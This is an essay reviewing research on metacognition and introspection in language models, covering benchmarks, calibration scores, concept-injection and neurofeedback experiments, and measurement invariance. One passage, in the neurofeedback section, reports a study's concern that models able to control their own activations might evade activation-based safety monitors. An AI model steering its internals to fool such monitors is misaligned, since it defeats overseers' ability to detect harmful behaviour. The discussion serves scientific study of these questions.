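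Private questions, which Burnell and colleagues recommend, make renewal less urgent, but outsiders can't inspect them for faults, which is why the independent audit matters. Sühr and colleagues mention another remedy, training all the models on the test task first so that none has an unfair advantage. This makes sense for a test of reading or arithmetic, but for metacognition the training would have to leave out the second response, because a model trained to withdraw its wrong answers would be learning the skill the test is meant to detect.

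### A questionnaire and two confidence tests

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest new benchmarks in this area, with 14,381 items. They cover 15 functions, which the researchers group under metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. The researchers tested 18 models, the newest from 2025, and gave 153 of the items to 36 people.

One of the three metacognition tasks is a human questionnaire, the Metacognition Self-Assessment Scale. The model rates from 1 to 5 how well each statement applies to itself. People can answer from years of experience of their own thinking, though they can misjudge themselves too. A language model's ratings may only repeat what people write, so this is the kind of borrowing from human tests that Sühr and colleagues warn against.

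Another task asks for a confidence rating, from 0 to 100%, on difficult questions from two existing AI benchmarks. The score is one minus the expected calibration error. To calculate the error, the experimenters sort answers into ten groups by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

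Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m*, and *n* is the total. The man in Fleming and Lau's example, who says "60%" every time and is right 60% of the time, has an error of zero and would score 100. The woman who rates every right answer at 90% and every wrong one at 80% has an error of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38, so she would score 62. Her excellent sensitivity does not raise her score, because the task is intended to measure calibration and does so.

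In the remaining metacognition task, a model solves a problem that contains irrelevant conditions and then lists the conditions it used. Li and colleagues compare the list with the conditions needed to solve the problem only when the model's answer is right. But a careful reader could produce the same list from the problem alone, so the task doesn't require any information about the model's own reasoning.

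A fourth task, which Li and colleagues place under self-awareness, is also metacognitive in the sense used here. After answering a question, the model reports, "yes" or "no", whether it thinks it knows how to solve it. The score is the share of answers that are either right and marked "yes" or wrong and marked "no", so it depends on ability at the task as well as self-knowledge. A model that is right 90% of the time can score 90% by always answering "yes", while one that is right half the time and correctly sorts 70% of both its right and its wrong answers scores only 70%.

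The best model scored 66.8 overall on the items that people also took. Engineers averaged 66.7, PhD students 65.8 and high-school students 62.7, while the median model scored 57.9. Li and colleagues report that most models fell well short of people in metacognition and self-awareness. Because of how they score the tasks, part of that gap may reflect differences in accuracy or general confidence. They also tested just 12 people in each of the three groups, which is far from the representative sample that Burnell and colleagues ask for, though few AI benchmarks in this area test any people.

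### Revision alone and under social pressure

*MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a new procedure. It examines whether a model changes its mind for good reasons, and is meant to distinguish the model's own reconsideration from giving in to others. The study tested 35 models on 130 problems in medical diagnosis, computer troubleshooting, code review, system design and statistics.

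A model first analyses the problem alone and states its confidence in five claims. In a new chat, it receives its analysis with a checklist, which it uses to identify its least certain claim, the best counter-argument to its most confident one, and any contradictions. It may then revise its answer. In another chat, it receives its original analysis with the responses of eight other AI models and a summary of the majority view, and may revise again. The change after the checklist is supposed to show self-revision, and the difference between the two revisions is supposed to show social influence.

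The separation is useful but imperfect. As Abtahi and colleagues describe it, the social step doesn't include the checklist, so the two conditions differ in more than the presence of other opinions. In a check on five models, the models revised an average of 37% of their claims without the checklist and 96% with it. A model that revises nearly every claim when prompted isn't being selective about which claims it changes. Because the original analysis arrives as text in a new chat, the model may also be reviewing it much as it would review someone else's work. Researchers could test this by giving models another system's analysis labelled as their own.

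Scoring is also difficult because 100 of the 130 problems deliberately have no single right answer. For these, part of the score depends on whether a model's confidence moves towards the share of 28 other models that agreed with the majority. If that share is 75%, a model that lowers its confidence from 90% to 70% reduces its squared error from 0.0225 to 0.0025 and gains credit, even if its first estimate was better justified. The scoring therefore rewards agreement with other models, although the benchmark is partly about resisting them. Abtahi and colleagues state that they don't measure metacognitive accuracy in the sense of meta-d'.

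Their leaderboard doesn't support the claim in their paper's subtitle that scale improves evaluation (the ability to judge the quality of reasoning) but not control (the ability to act on that judgment and resist unjustified pressure).

| Model | Evaluation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 46.3 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61.2 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.0 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 82.3 |
| Gemma-3N 4B | 16.7 | 9.8 |
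| Gemma-2 9B | 38.9 | 39.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 69.7 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 72.9 | 80.1 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 62.3 | 69.7 |

In both model families, control scores rise and fall with evaluation scores. Among the GPT models, control increases at every step, gaining 20 points in total while evaluation gains 21. Across all the models, the benchmark's four abilities are so closely related that a single general factor accounts for 80% of the variation in the judges' scores. The judges are language models, and Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may favour a certain style of writing.

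Abtahi and colleagues also report that evaluation was the weakest ability in all 35 models. But in the leaderboard, five models score lower in another ability than in evaluation, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which came first overall. And if the judges mark evaluation more strictly than the other abilities, nearly every model will look weakest at it.

In the best part of the study, a smaller experiment with 11 models, Abtahi and colleagues reversed the figures for the majority view on 30 problems with known answers and left the other models' arguments unchanged. The scores of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed by 0.2 points, while Mistral Small 3.1's changed by 11.6. The experiment separates models that follow arguments from models that follow the majority figures, much as controls in animal experiments separate one cue from another. This distinction matters wherever several AI systems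 work together, though following a good argument may depend more on reasoning about others' claims than on monitoring one's own.

### Checking the benchmarks that exist

Researchers could also look for metacognition in benchmarks they already have. For a bachelor's thesis, *Metacognition and critical thinking*, Jiang Chen (2024) had GPT-4 rate questions from two large benchmark collections on how much critical thinking they need, how hard it is to tell what one knows from what one doesn't, and how hard it is to pick out relevant information. Jiang Chen then used the ratings to predict which questions various models would get right. Larger models showed some signs of metacognitive ability, and the three separate ratings predicted success better than a single combined one.

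A question can be hard for many reasons, so Jiang Chen also had GPT-4 rate general difficulty and included benchmarks without a strong metacognitive element for comparison. But the model only answers the questions and doesn't judge its own performance. If it gets a metacognitively demanding question right, it may have monitored itself or simply known the answer. The method can help designers choose questions, but it can't replace a test that includes self-judgments.

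### Where new procedures are missing

Researchers can compare the abilities listed by Burnell and colleagues with existing tests to see which gaps need a new paradigm and which need only new questions or better controls.

| Ability | Established test | Version for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of limits | People predict whether they can do a task | Models say whether they know how to solve a problem | Controls for what an outsider could predict |
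| Calibration | People rate confidence in their answers | Models give the same ratings | Fresh questions, and a separate score for sensitivity |
| Judgments of learning | People study word pairs and predict what they will recall | No close equivalent, because the model can reread the list | A new procedure |
| Error monitoring | People signal their own slips in fast tasks | Models keep or withdraw answers when asked | A test of errors noticed without a prompt |
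| Source judgments | People say whether they heard, read or imagined something | Models pick out text they wrote | A procedure for facts learned from different sources |
| Error correction | People revise answers they think are wrong | Models revise after a checklist | Known right answers, and revision without a prompt |
| Choice of learning strategy | People choose what to study again | Models can ask for a hint | A procedure with real learning and limited study |

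Workable tests of calibration and knowledge of limits already exist, and most of their shortcomings are in scoring and controls. Experimenters could test error monitoring and error correction with ordinary tasks if they stopped telling the model to check its work and counted how often it did so without being asked. They would also need to count needless corrections, because a model that doubts every answer will catch all its errors even if it can't tell which answers are wrong.

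The largest gaps are in abilities that involve learning. Experimenters could give a model something uncertain to predict by training it on invented facts, showing it some once and others many times. They could then ask the model which facts it would be able to recall and test it on all of them. Because the experimenters would invent the facts and control how often the model saw each one, they could match the two groups for length and topic, so that little in the facts themselves would show which ones the model had learned well.

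The same method could test source judgments. Half the invented facts could appear only in news reports and half only in letters, with style and subject matter balanced, and researchers could then ask the model where it learned each one. People answer similar questions in source-memory experiments, but researchers rarely control their learning so completely.

Experimenters could test the choice of strategy by letting the model pick a limited number of facts for further training and comparing its gains with those from randomly chosen facts. A second comparison should use facts picked by another model that had seen only the questions. If the model's own choices produced larger gains than both alternatives, it would have used information about its learning that isn't available from the questions alone.

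## The case for tests that look inside the model

If a model could choose its own training material better than an outsider could, it would have privileged access, meaning information about its own state that the input doesn't supply. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of people's access to their own hunger.

Singh and colleagues find that one popular kind of test for language models doesn't require such access. Even a test that did require it wouldn't show whether the model meets their other condition, second-order computation. Showing that requires evidence about how the model produces its reports.

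### Privileged access and second-order computation

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word in the text. A test that looks inside the model reads or changes these activations.

A model's report can depend on its activations without being introspective. When a model labels a film review as negative, it uses activations that represent the review's tone. Singh and colleagues point out that nobody thinks this shows that the model introspects. The activations are about the review, and the model doesn't need to represent the activations themselves. Second-order computation does require the model to represent them, for example with a representation that means "my answer was a guess".

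Their other example is a simple rule. Suppose that tampering with a model makes its activations unusually large. A rule could then print "my activations were altered" whenever

‖*h*‖ > τ,

where ‖*h*‖ is the size of the activations and τ is a fixed threshold. The rule would be accurate, and an outsider who saw only the input couldn't match it. But it would work like the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the room warms up without representing the temperature as such. A system that really monitored itself could give exactly the same reports as this rule, so the reports can't show which of the two produced them.

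Privileged access is also hard to define. An undisturbed model's activations follow entirely from its input and its weights, the numbers set in training, so anyone with a copy of the model could compute them. "Not recoverable from the input" therefore has to mean that some particular outsider with limited means couldn't recover the information.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, count a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about the system's internal states than any process that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. If an outsider can do as well with the same computation, asking the model has no practical advantage.

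*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition of introspection, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. Song and colleagues object that a patient who reads a thermometer and correctly reports a fever would then be introspecting.

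Comsa and Shanahan's example was a model that wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Song and colleagues repeated this test with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real temperature. Models that judged their own sentences did no better than chance, and no better than other models that judged the same sentences.

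However, the software applies temperature after the network has computed the probabilities for the next word, so no activation records the setting. The result counts against the lightweight definition, but it provides little evidence about states that the network does compute.

In other studies, models have passed stricter tests of privileged access. Singh and colleagues describe one by Felix Binder and colleagues, who gave models extra training in predicting their own behaviour. The models then predicted it better than other models with the same information could. But a model can do this by simulating itself. If asked whether its answer to a sum would be even, it could work out the answer and check. Other models can't simulate it this way, but the computation is still about the sum rather than the model itself.

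Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 invented people, each with randomly chosen weights for five features of, say, a refrigerator. When they asked the model how much each feature mattered, its reports had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights that drove its choices, compared with 0.10 for an untrained model's guesses. An outsider who watched enough choices could estimate the weights too, so whether this counts as privileged access depends on what the outsider is allowed to do. And the model might be recalling a stored fact about its preferences rather than monitoring its decisions as it makes them.

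### Predicting labels made from activations

People can learn to control their own brain activity through neurofeedback. In a typical experiment, a volunteer looks at pictures of spiders while a scanner converts her brain activity into a fear score, which she tries to lower. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted this procedure for language models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*.

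They took sentences that describe moral or immoral behaviour, such as a parent telling a crying baby that she loves her or that she hates her. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations into a single list *h* and computed a score,

*s* = *w* · *h*,

where *w* is a direction that the experimenters choose. Sentences with high scores got one label and sentences with low scores got the other. The model then saw a series of labelled sentences and had to label a new one. Nobody told it what the labels meant.

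One of the directions best separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate as it saw more examples. It did best with the moral direction, and among the principal components it did better with those that explained more of the variation. Its accuracy still remained well below what an ideal observer of the activations could achieve. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor only a small part of their own activity.

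In another task, the model had to shift its score up or down. It often succeeded when it could write its own sentence, and the effect was much smaller but still present when the experimenters supplied the sentence. The result worried Ji-An and colleagues because some safety systems monitor a model's activations for signs of harmful behaviour, and a model that could control its activations might evade detection.

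#### The labels without the activations

Singh and colleagues tested whether the model needed information about its activations. If the labels separate moral from immoral sentences, the model can label a new sentence by judging its content. They therefore shuffled the moral labels before computing the direction, so the new labels still came from the activations but no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. Accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always giving the more common label. Llama 3.1 70B and a Qwen model gave similar results.

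For the principal components, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's representation of each word before any layer had processed it in context. These classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did, so the words alone were enough to do the task.

They found the same problem in a study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models read false claims, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The experimenters measured how strongly the true and the false answer showed up in the model's activations, sorted each measurement into one of three levels, and had the model predict the level. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right 42% to 54% of the time. Simple classifiers that received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 50% to 57% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because the classifiers learned from at least 450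 examples and the models from 30, but it shows that the names contain most of the information needed for the task.

Singh and colleagues claim only that the original results don't require privileged access, and their evidence for this is convincing. It also applies to the control task, in which a model could raise its score by writing a more moral sentence. The evidence doesn't prove that the models ignored their activations. The shuffled labels made the test particularly hard, since an arbitrary direction may play no part in how the model works, and people can't report the activity of an arbitrary set of neurons either.

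### Injecting a concept

In 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised a test that surface cues can't solve, because the experimenter changes the activations and leaves the text alone. He describes it in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To find a direction for a concept such as bread, he recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words:

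*v* = *h*(bread) − average *h*(other words).

He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its mind, asked whether it detected one, and on some trials added a multiple of *v* to its activations:

*h* → *h* + α*v*.

Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect one.

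Lindsey set four criteria for introspective awareness. A model's report about its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend causally on that state. The model must not work out the report by reading its own output, and it must register the state internally before reporting it. This last requirement resembles second-order computation, and Lindsey acknowledges that he has only indirect evidence for it. A model with an injected urge to say "love" could start a sentence with "I am thinking about" and finish it with "love" without first registering the urge. He therefore asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual, which it couldn't answer from the urge alone.

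An injection might also make a model say "yes" to everything. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions that the model would normally answer "no", and the injections did not make "yes" answers more common. Random directions triggered a report on only 9 of 100 trials, and only at higher strengths.

In another experiment, closer to everyday error monitoring, he inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When he also injected the word's concept into the activations before that point, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own. This suggests its answer depended partly on its earlier activations, not just on whether the word fitted the conversation.

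#### The same concept through the prompt

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection requires privileged access. They object that in Lindsey's trials "somebody altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are always true together, so a correct report could mean either. They added a condition called "gaslight" that pushes the concept through the prompt without directly altering the activations. For example, they tell the model that it is obsessed with the concept and must bring it up in every response.

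The researchers had no access to Claude's activations, so they used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The table shows how often three of these models reported an injection when limited to a yes-or-no answer.

| Model | No manipulation | Concept injected | Concept in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

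Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often when the concept came through the prompt as when the experimenters had injected it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which reproduced Lindsey's pattern more clearly, also reported injections in many of the prompt trials.

With only two possible answers, the model may have chosen "injection" because it was the closest description of what the prompt did. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer, that somebody had manipulated the prompt. With one wording of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B answered "injection" on 40% of the real injections and "prompt manipulation" on 38%. They conclude that the model can't reliably tell the two apart and that its reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

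The same results are weak evidence that the model can tell an injection from a prompt manipulation. When the concept came through the prompt, the model answered "injection" on 17% of trials and "prompt manipulation" on 28%. When it reported any interference, it chose "injection" 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% after a prompt manipulation. The rates varied so much between concepts that this difference may not mean much.

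The choice of layer may also have made the task harder. In the main experiment, Singh and colleagues injected concepts into Llama 3.1 70B at layer 2 of 80, where the model detected them best. Activations at such an early layer still largely reflect individual words, so an injection there is similar to a change in the prompt. Lindsey's injections worked best much deeper in the network.

The three-way test shows that success in Lindsey's original design doesn't establish that a model knows somebody has altered its activations. Singh and colleagues don't treat it as a test of second-order computation, though. A system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from, just as you can have a tune in your head without knowing whether you heard it that morning. A system could also pass by recognising some telltale feature of injections.

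### Evidence about the mechanism

Lindsey's behavioural results did not show how the models detected injections. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the process in Gemma 3 27B, using 500 concepts. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on his work, but other researchers can repeat the study because the model is open.

When they injected concepts at layer 37 of 62, Gemma reported an injection on about 39% of trials and never gave a false alarm. They identified two kinds of internal feature behind these reports. The first kind, which they call evidence carriers, respond to the injection, each to its own kind of disturbance. For instance, some that respond to an injection of "granite" normally respond to geological terms. The evidence carriers suppress the second kind, called gates, which by default push the model towards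 answering "No". When the gates are weak enough, the model reports an injection.

Macar and colleagues then intervened on the gates. Resetting the most important ones to their normal values during an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' suppressed values into undisturbed runs made the model falsely report injections on up to 25.1% of trials. The gates therefore help cause the reports.

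Resetting the gates had much less effect on naming the concept. When the experimenters began the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, it named the concept on 46.2% of trials with the gates reset, compared with 57.7% without the reset. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) reached a similar conclusion from behaviour in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. The models they tested could detect that something had happened but often guessed what it was.

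A simpler explanation is that some injections happen to push the model towards "yes". Godet found that injections made Mistral 22B more inclined to agree even that one plus one is three. But Godet also found above-chance detection in a task without a yes-or-no answer. Macar and colleagues point out that if a single direction were responsible, pushing the activations in two opposite directions couldn't trigger a report both times. In Gemma, it did for 23.3% of the pairs of concepts that the model detected well.

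In Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, Lindsey said that the ability "emerged without training". Nobody had trained the models to detect injections, but the ability seems to depend on more general training. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B released copies from each stage of its training, and the ability first appeared after a stage that trained the model to prefer the better of two responses.

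Post-training can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts as they learn to refuse requests. An experimenter who saw only the unmodified model's answers would have greatly underestimated what it could detect.

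#### How close this comes to second-order computation

Singh and colleagues call this work a first step towards the evidence they want. They list three properties that would make it more plausible that an internal feature represents the model's own processing:

- The feature responds to the whole range of states it supposedly represents.
- The model uses it for other purposes, such as hedging an answer.
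- It follows the state itself and not just a cue that usually goes with it.

Gemma's gates partly meet the first requirement, because they respond to injections of many different concepts. The experiments don't show whether the model uses them for anything except answering questions about injections. The gates may not meet the last requirement, because they weaken as an injection gets stronger, regardless of its direction, as a detector of large disturbances would. Macar and colleagues ruled out the size of the injected vector as the reason the model detects some concepts and not others, but they did not test whether a prompt that created a similar disturbance would also suppress the gates.

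It is also unclear how much detecting injections reveals about states that arise naturally. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports a moderate overlap between the parts of a model that report injected signals and those that report the model's own signals, which is encouraging for Lindsey's method. However, the models had extra training, and the results neither support nor rule out privileged access in models without it.

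### Whether the standard is too high

Researchers who report positive results can answer that they never claimed introspection in the strong sense. Ji-An and colleagues say their terms don't imply human-like mechanisms. Lindsey writes of "functional" awareness and warns that it may not have the philosophical significance that awareness has in people. Singh and colleagues accept this but think a phrase like "introspective awareness" still suggests the stronger sense.

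A more serious reply is that people might not meet the standard either. Singh and colleagues' standard is a dedicated ability to inspect one's own states. Some philosophers doubt that people have one, including Carruthers, who thinks people interpret themselves much as they interpret others. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) reports that some researchers link introspection closely to consciousness, while others call it an elaborate illusion. A test that presupposes one of these theories could fail a model for lacking something that people lack too.

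Psychologists rarely look for evidence from inside the brain when they test metacognition in people. They more often compare how well mathematical models of first-order and second-order confidence fit people's behaviour. Animal researchers have sometimes recorded from neurons, as Kepecs and colleagues did in rats. Singh and colleagues credit such work with advancing the debate about animals, and argue that we can reasonably expect more of AI research because every computation in a language model is open to inspection.

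The reply works better against the requirement of second-order computation than against that of privileged access. Hampton and others have long tried to rule out public cues in animal experiments, so asking AI researchers to do the same holds them to no special standard. Requiring second-order computation is much stricter, and Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for it, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. Researchers can reasonably treat it as a goal for a theory of metacognition without requiring it in every useful test.

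### What access adds and what it costs

Lindsey can check a model's report that it is thinking about bread because he injected that concept himself, whereas nobody can check the same report from a person. Macar and colleagues could also change a small group of features inside the model and see whether the reports stopped. Experiments that disrupt part of a monkey's prefrontal cortex follow the same logic but are far less precise.

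This precision requires access to the model's weights, which companies often keep private. Outsiders can run the Delegate Game on any model that responds to text, but they can't inject a concept into Claude. They have to rely on Anthropic's results or test open models that may work differently.

The results also have no direct human counterpart. Nobody can inject the concept of bread into a person's brain, so Claude's 20% can't be compared with a human score. Neurofeedback allows a closer comparison because people do it too, but human and animal subjects usually practise for hours or days, whereas Ji-An's models saw only examples in a prompt, with no change to their weights.

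Injection can also put a model into a state that ordinary text would never produce. At high strengths, the models Lindsey tested wrote garbled text or lost track of who they were. One model, injected with "vegetables", wrote that fruit and vegetables were good for it. Experimenters therefore have to search for settings that work, and Singh and colleagues tried up to 60 combinations of layer and strength for a single model. They retested the best combinations on new trials to guard against lucky results, but the scores still reflect each model's performance at the settings that suited it best.

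Detecting an injected word is also quite different from knowing that an answer is wrong. Kumaran and colleagues came closer to the kind of metacognition that psychologists usually test when they raised Gemma's internal confidence and found that it abstained less. The questions stayed the same, so their length, topic or difficulty can't explain the change. Researchers could use the same control in other opt-out tests wherever they have the model's weights. This would show that an internal signal affects the decision to decline, although the model might use that signal without representing it as its own uncertainty.

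## Whether a score means the same thing in a person and in a model

Changing a model's activations can show that an internal signal drives its decision to decline, but not that its score is comparable with a person's. If a person and a model both have an M-ratio of 0.8, the ratio describes their confidence ratings in the same way, but different abilities could have produced those ratings.

Psychologists face this problem when they move a test from one group of people to another. Suppose a school gives a maths test made of long word problems to native speakers and to pupils who are still learning the language. Two pupils who are equally good at maths may get different scores, because the test also measures reading. The test lacks measurement invariance, the condition that the same score reflects the same ability in both groups. Sühr and colleagues, who oppose using human tests on AI, point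 out that comparisons between people and models aren't valid without measurement invariance.

### How psychologists test for invariance

Researchers start with a formula for how a trait or ability produces an answer. In its simplest form, it is

*x* = τ + λ*w* + ε.

Here *x* is the answer to one question, *w* is the respondent's level of the trait, and ε is everything else that affects the answer. The loading, λ, is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. The intercept, τ, is the expected answer when *w* is zero.

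Researchers first check that the formula fits each group's answers. They then require the loadings (λ) to be the same in both groups and check whether the fit gets clearly worse. If it doesn't, they do the same with the intercepts (τ). Suppose λ is 1 in both groups, but τ is 3 for people and 4 for language models. A one-point gap between two models then means the same as a one-point gap between two people, but a model that scores 4 has no more of the trait than a person who scores 3. If λ is 1 for people and 0.5 for models, even the gaps aren't comparable.

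Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, giving GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a questionnaire that measures five personality traits in people. They had each model answer as 100 different characters. People's answers group into the five traits, but none of the models' answers did. On an index where 0.95 counts as an acceptable fit, one version of the theory reached 0.90 for people and at most 0.61 for the models. The models' fit was too poor to make comparing loadings and intercepts worthwhile. A conventional reliability check would not have revealed the problem, because GPT-4's Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.90, compared with 0.87 for people.

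A model's answers can be consistent without reflecting a trait. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compared the answers of 56 language models and 20,993 people to a 300-item personality questionnaire. Some items are reversed, so an anxious person agrees that she worries and disagrees that she stays calm. A respondent who just favours high numbers agrees with both.

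Let θ be a respondent's trait level, *b* a general bias towards high or low numbers, and *m* the midpoint of the scale. The expected average answers are

- θ + *b* on ordinary items,
- 2*m* − θ + *b* on reversed items.

If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of the two averages across respondents is Var(*b*) − Var(θ). Their correlation, ρ, is therefore negative when respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive when they differ mainly in bias. With enough items, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation between respondents. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variation in people and 84% in models. Across all five traits, the share was 9% to 16% in people and 81% to 90% in models.

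Meyer and colleagues found the same problem in behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. If option B is always the risky lottery, a model that always picks B appears to like risk. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, the models' answers agreed less with one another the more evenly a test mixed ordinary and reversed items (correlation −0.95), and the agreement fell to about zero on balanced tests. Replacing self-reports with choices, as animal researchers do, is therefore not enough to make a test valid for a model.

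### Applying this to metacognition

Published tests of invariance mainly cover personality and similar traits, and there seems to be no full test for metacognition scores. However, the design of some metacognition tests protects against simple response bias. In a keep-or-withdraw test, a subject should keep right answers and withdraw wrong ones, so the two kinds of answer work like ordinary and reverse-scored items. A model that always says "keep" gets a withdraw delta of zero.

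Scores that combine right and wrong answers can reward a model for always claiming to know. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in a separate prompt, whether they knew the answer. Gemini 3 Flash's claims matched its results on 90.7% of the questions, the best score of three commercial models. But it claimed to know 96% of the answers, and it would have scored 92.7% if it had always said yes. On type 2 d', which treats right and wrong answers separately, it scored 0.68, the lowest of the three.

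A strong response habit can also hide whatever monitoring a model has. Clinical psychologists check for such habits before they interpret a personality test, and Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, proposes a similar check for language models. It flags four of the 20 models in his battery, whose keep-or-withdraw responses he thinks nobody should interpret. Two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 80B Think, kept at least 95% of their wrong answers. For DeepSeek R1, keeping an answer correlated at −0.80 with the answer being right. Reversing R1's decisions would therefore give a good guide to which answers to trust, although Cacioli treats this result as a lack of useful information.

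Unlike personality scores, metacognition scores don't depend on a sample of people. The same score can still reflect different abilities in a person and in a model, because they find different questions hard. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) found that models' responses to exam questions were only modestly correlated with people's. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a national test in Brazil.

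Suppose a quiz contains questions that are all about equally hard for people, but half are trivial for a model and the other half are too hard for it. The model can sort most of its right answers from its wrong ones by telling the two halves apart, while people have to judge each answer individually. The model could therefore get a higher metacognition score than people without being any better at judging individual answers. Dividing by d' corrects for average accuracy but not for this difference in how difficulty varies across questions.

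Translation also makes scores harder to interpret. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites evidence that models' scores on human scales shift by 5% to 20% when the same item appears in another language.

### The rating scale

People and models also use rating scales differently. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer questions about general knowledge, maths and common misconceptions, and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Three values made up 78% to 92% of each model's ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 on 68% of the questions, but got only 79% of those right.

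Dai and Wang then changed the scale and added a seventh model. Every model's M-ratio was between 0.03 and 0.08 higher on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2's rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89. Every model had its lowest M-ratio on a scale from 0 to 5.

Models may favour round numbers because such numbers are so common in their training text. Among the ratings that two open-weight models were most likely to give on the 0–100 scale, multiples of five held over 90% of the probability. On the 0–20 scale they held less than 70%, although multiples of five make up a similar share of both scales.

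Dai and Wang cite a recommendation from human research to use rating scales with five to seven options, but the models in their study did best with 21. Using the same scale for both may therefore put either people or models at a disadvantage, while using separate scales would make their scores harder to compare.

The preference for round numbers is clear, but the advantage of the 0–20 scale is less certain. In one version of their analysis, Dai and Wang counted a rating as confident only if it was above 90% of the maximum. On the 0–100 scale, this excludes 90, the rating the Llama 4 models gave most often. On the 0–20 scale, only 19 and 20 count as confident, and on the 0–5 scale, only 5 does. Changing the scale therefore changes what counts as confident. Dai and Wang acknowledge that analyzing the full range of ratings would be better.

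As described, the calculation takes both d' and meta-d' from the confidence ratings. This resembles the mistake that Cacioli corrected in his study of open questions. The resulting M-ratios therefore can't be compared with human ones.

### What counts as the subject

It isn't clear whether a language model is more like one person or a population. When Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the personality questionnaire without assigning them a character, most answers didn't vary at any of three temperatures. Answers varied when the models played the 100 characters, but the experimenters had supplied that variation. Similarly, one actor's answers in 100 roles would be weak evidence of how 100 people differ.

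Meyer and colleagues treated each model in its default state as one respondent, though they accept that nobody has settled what a "model individual" is. This approach suits comparing products. But testing one model 100 times only gives a more precise score for that model. It can't support a claim about language models in general, just as 100 sessions with one volunteer can't support a claim about people in general.

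Some scores may be fairly stable across prompts. When Dai and Wang told GPT-5.2 to act as a well-calibrated forecaster, its M-ratio on general-knowledge questions hardly changed, and reversing the labels on the scale lowered it only slightly. This result comes from one model and one set of questions, and the doubts about their M-ratio apply to it too.

Tools make it harder to decide what to test. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its instructions and built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and the bare model may not perform like the finished product. They acknowledge the drawback that this can resemble deciding a person has become more intelligent because she has a calculator. They also say that people taking the test should have the same tools.

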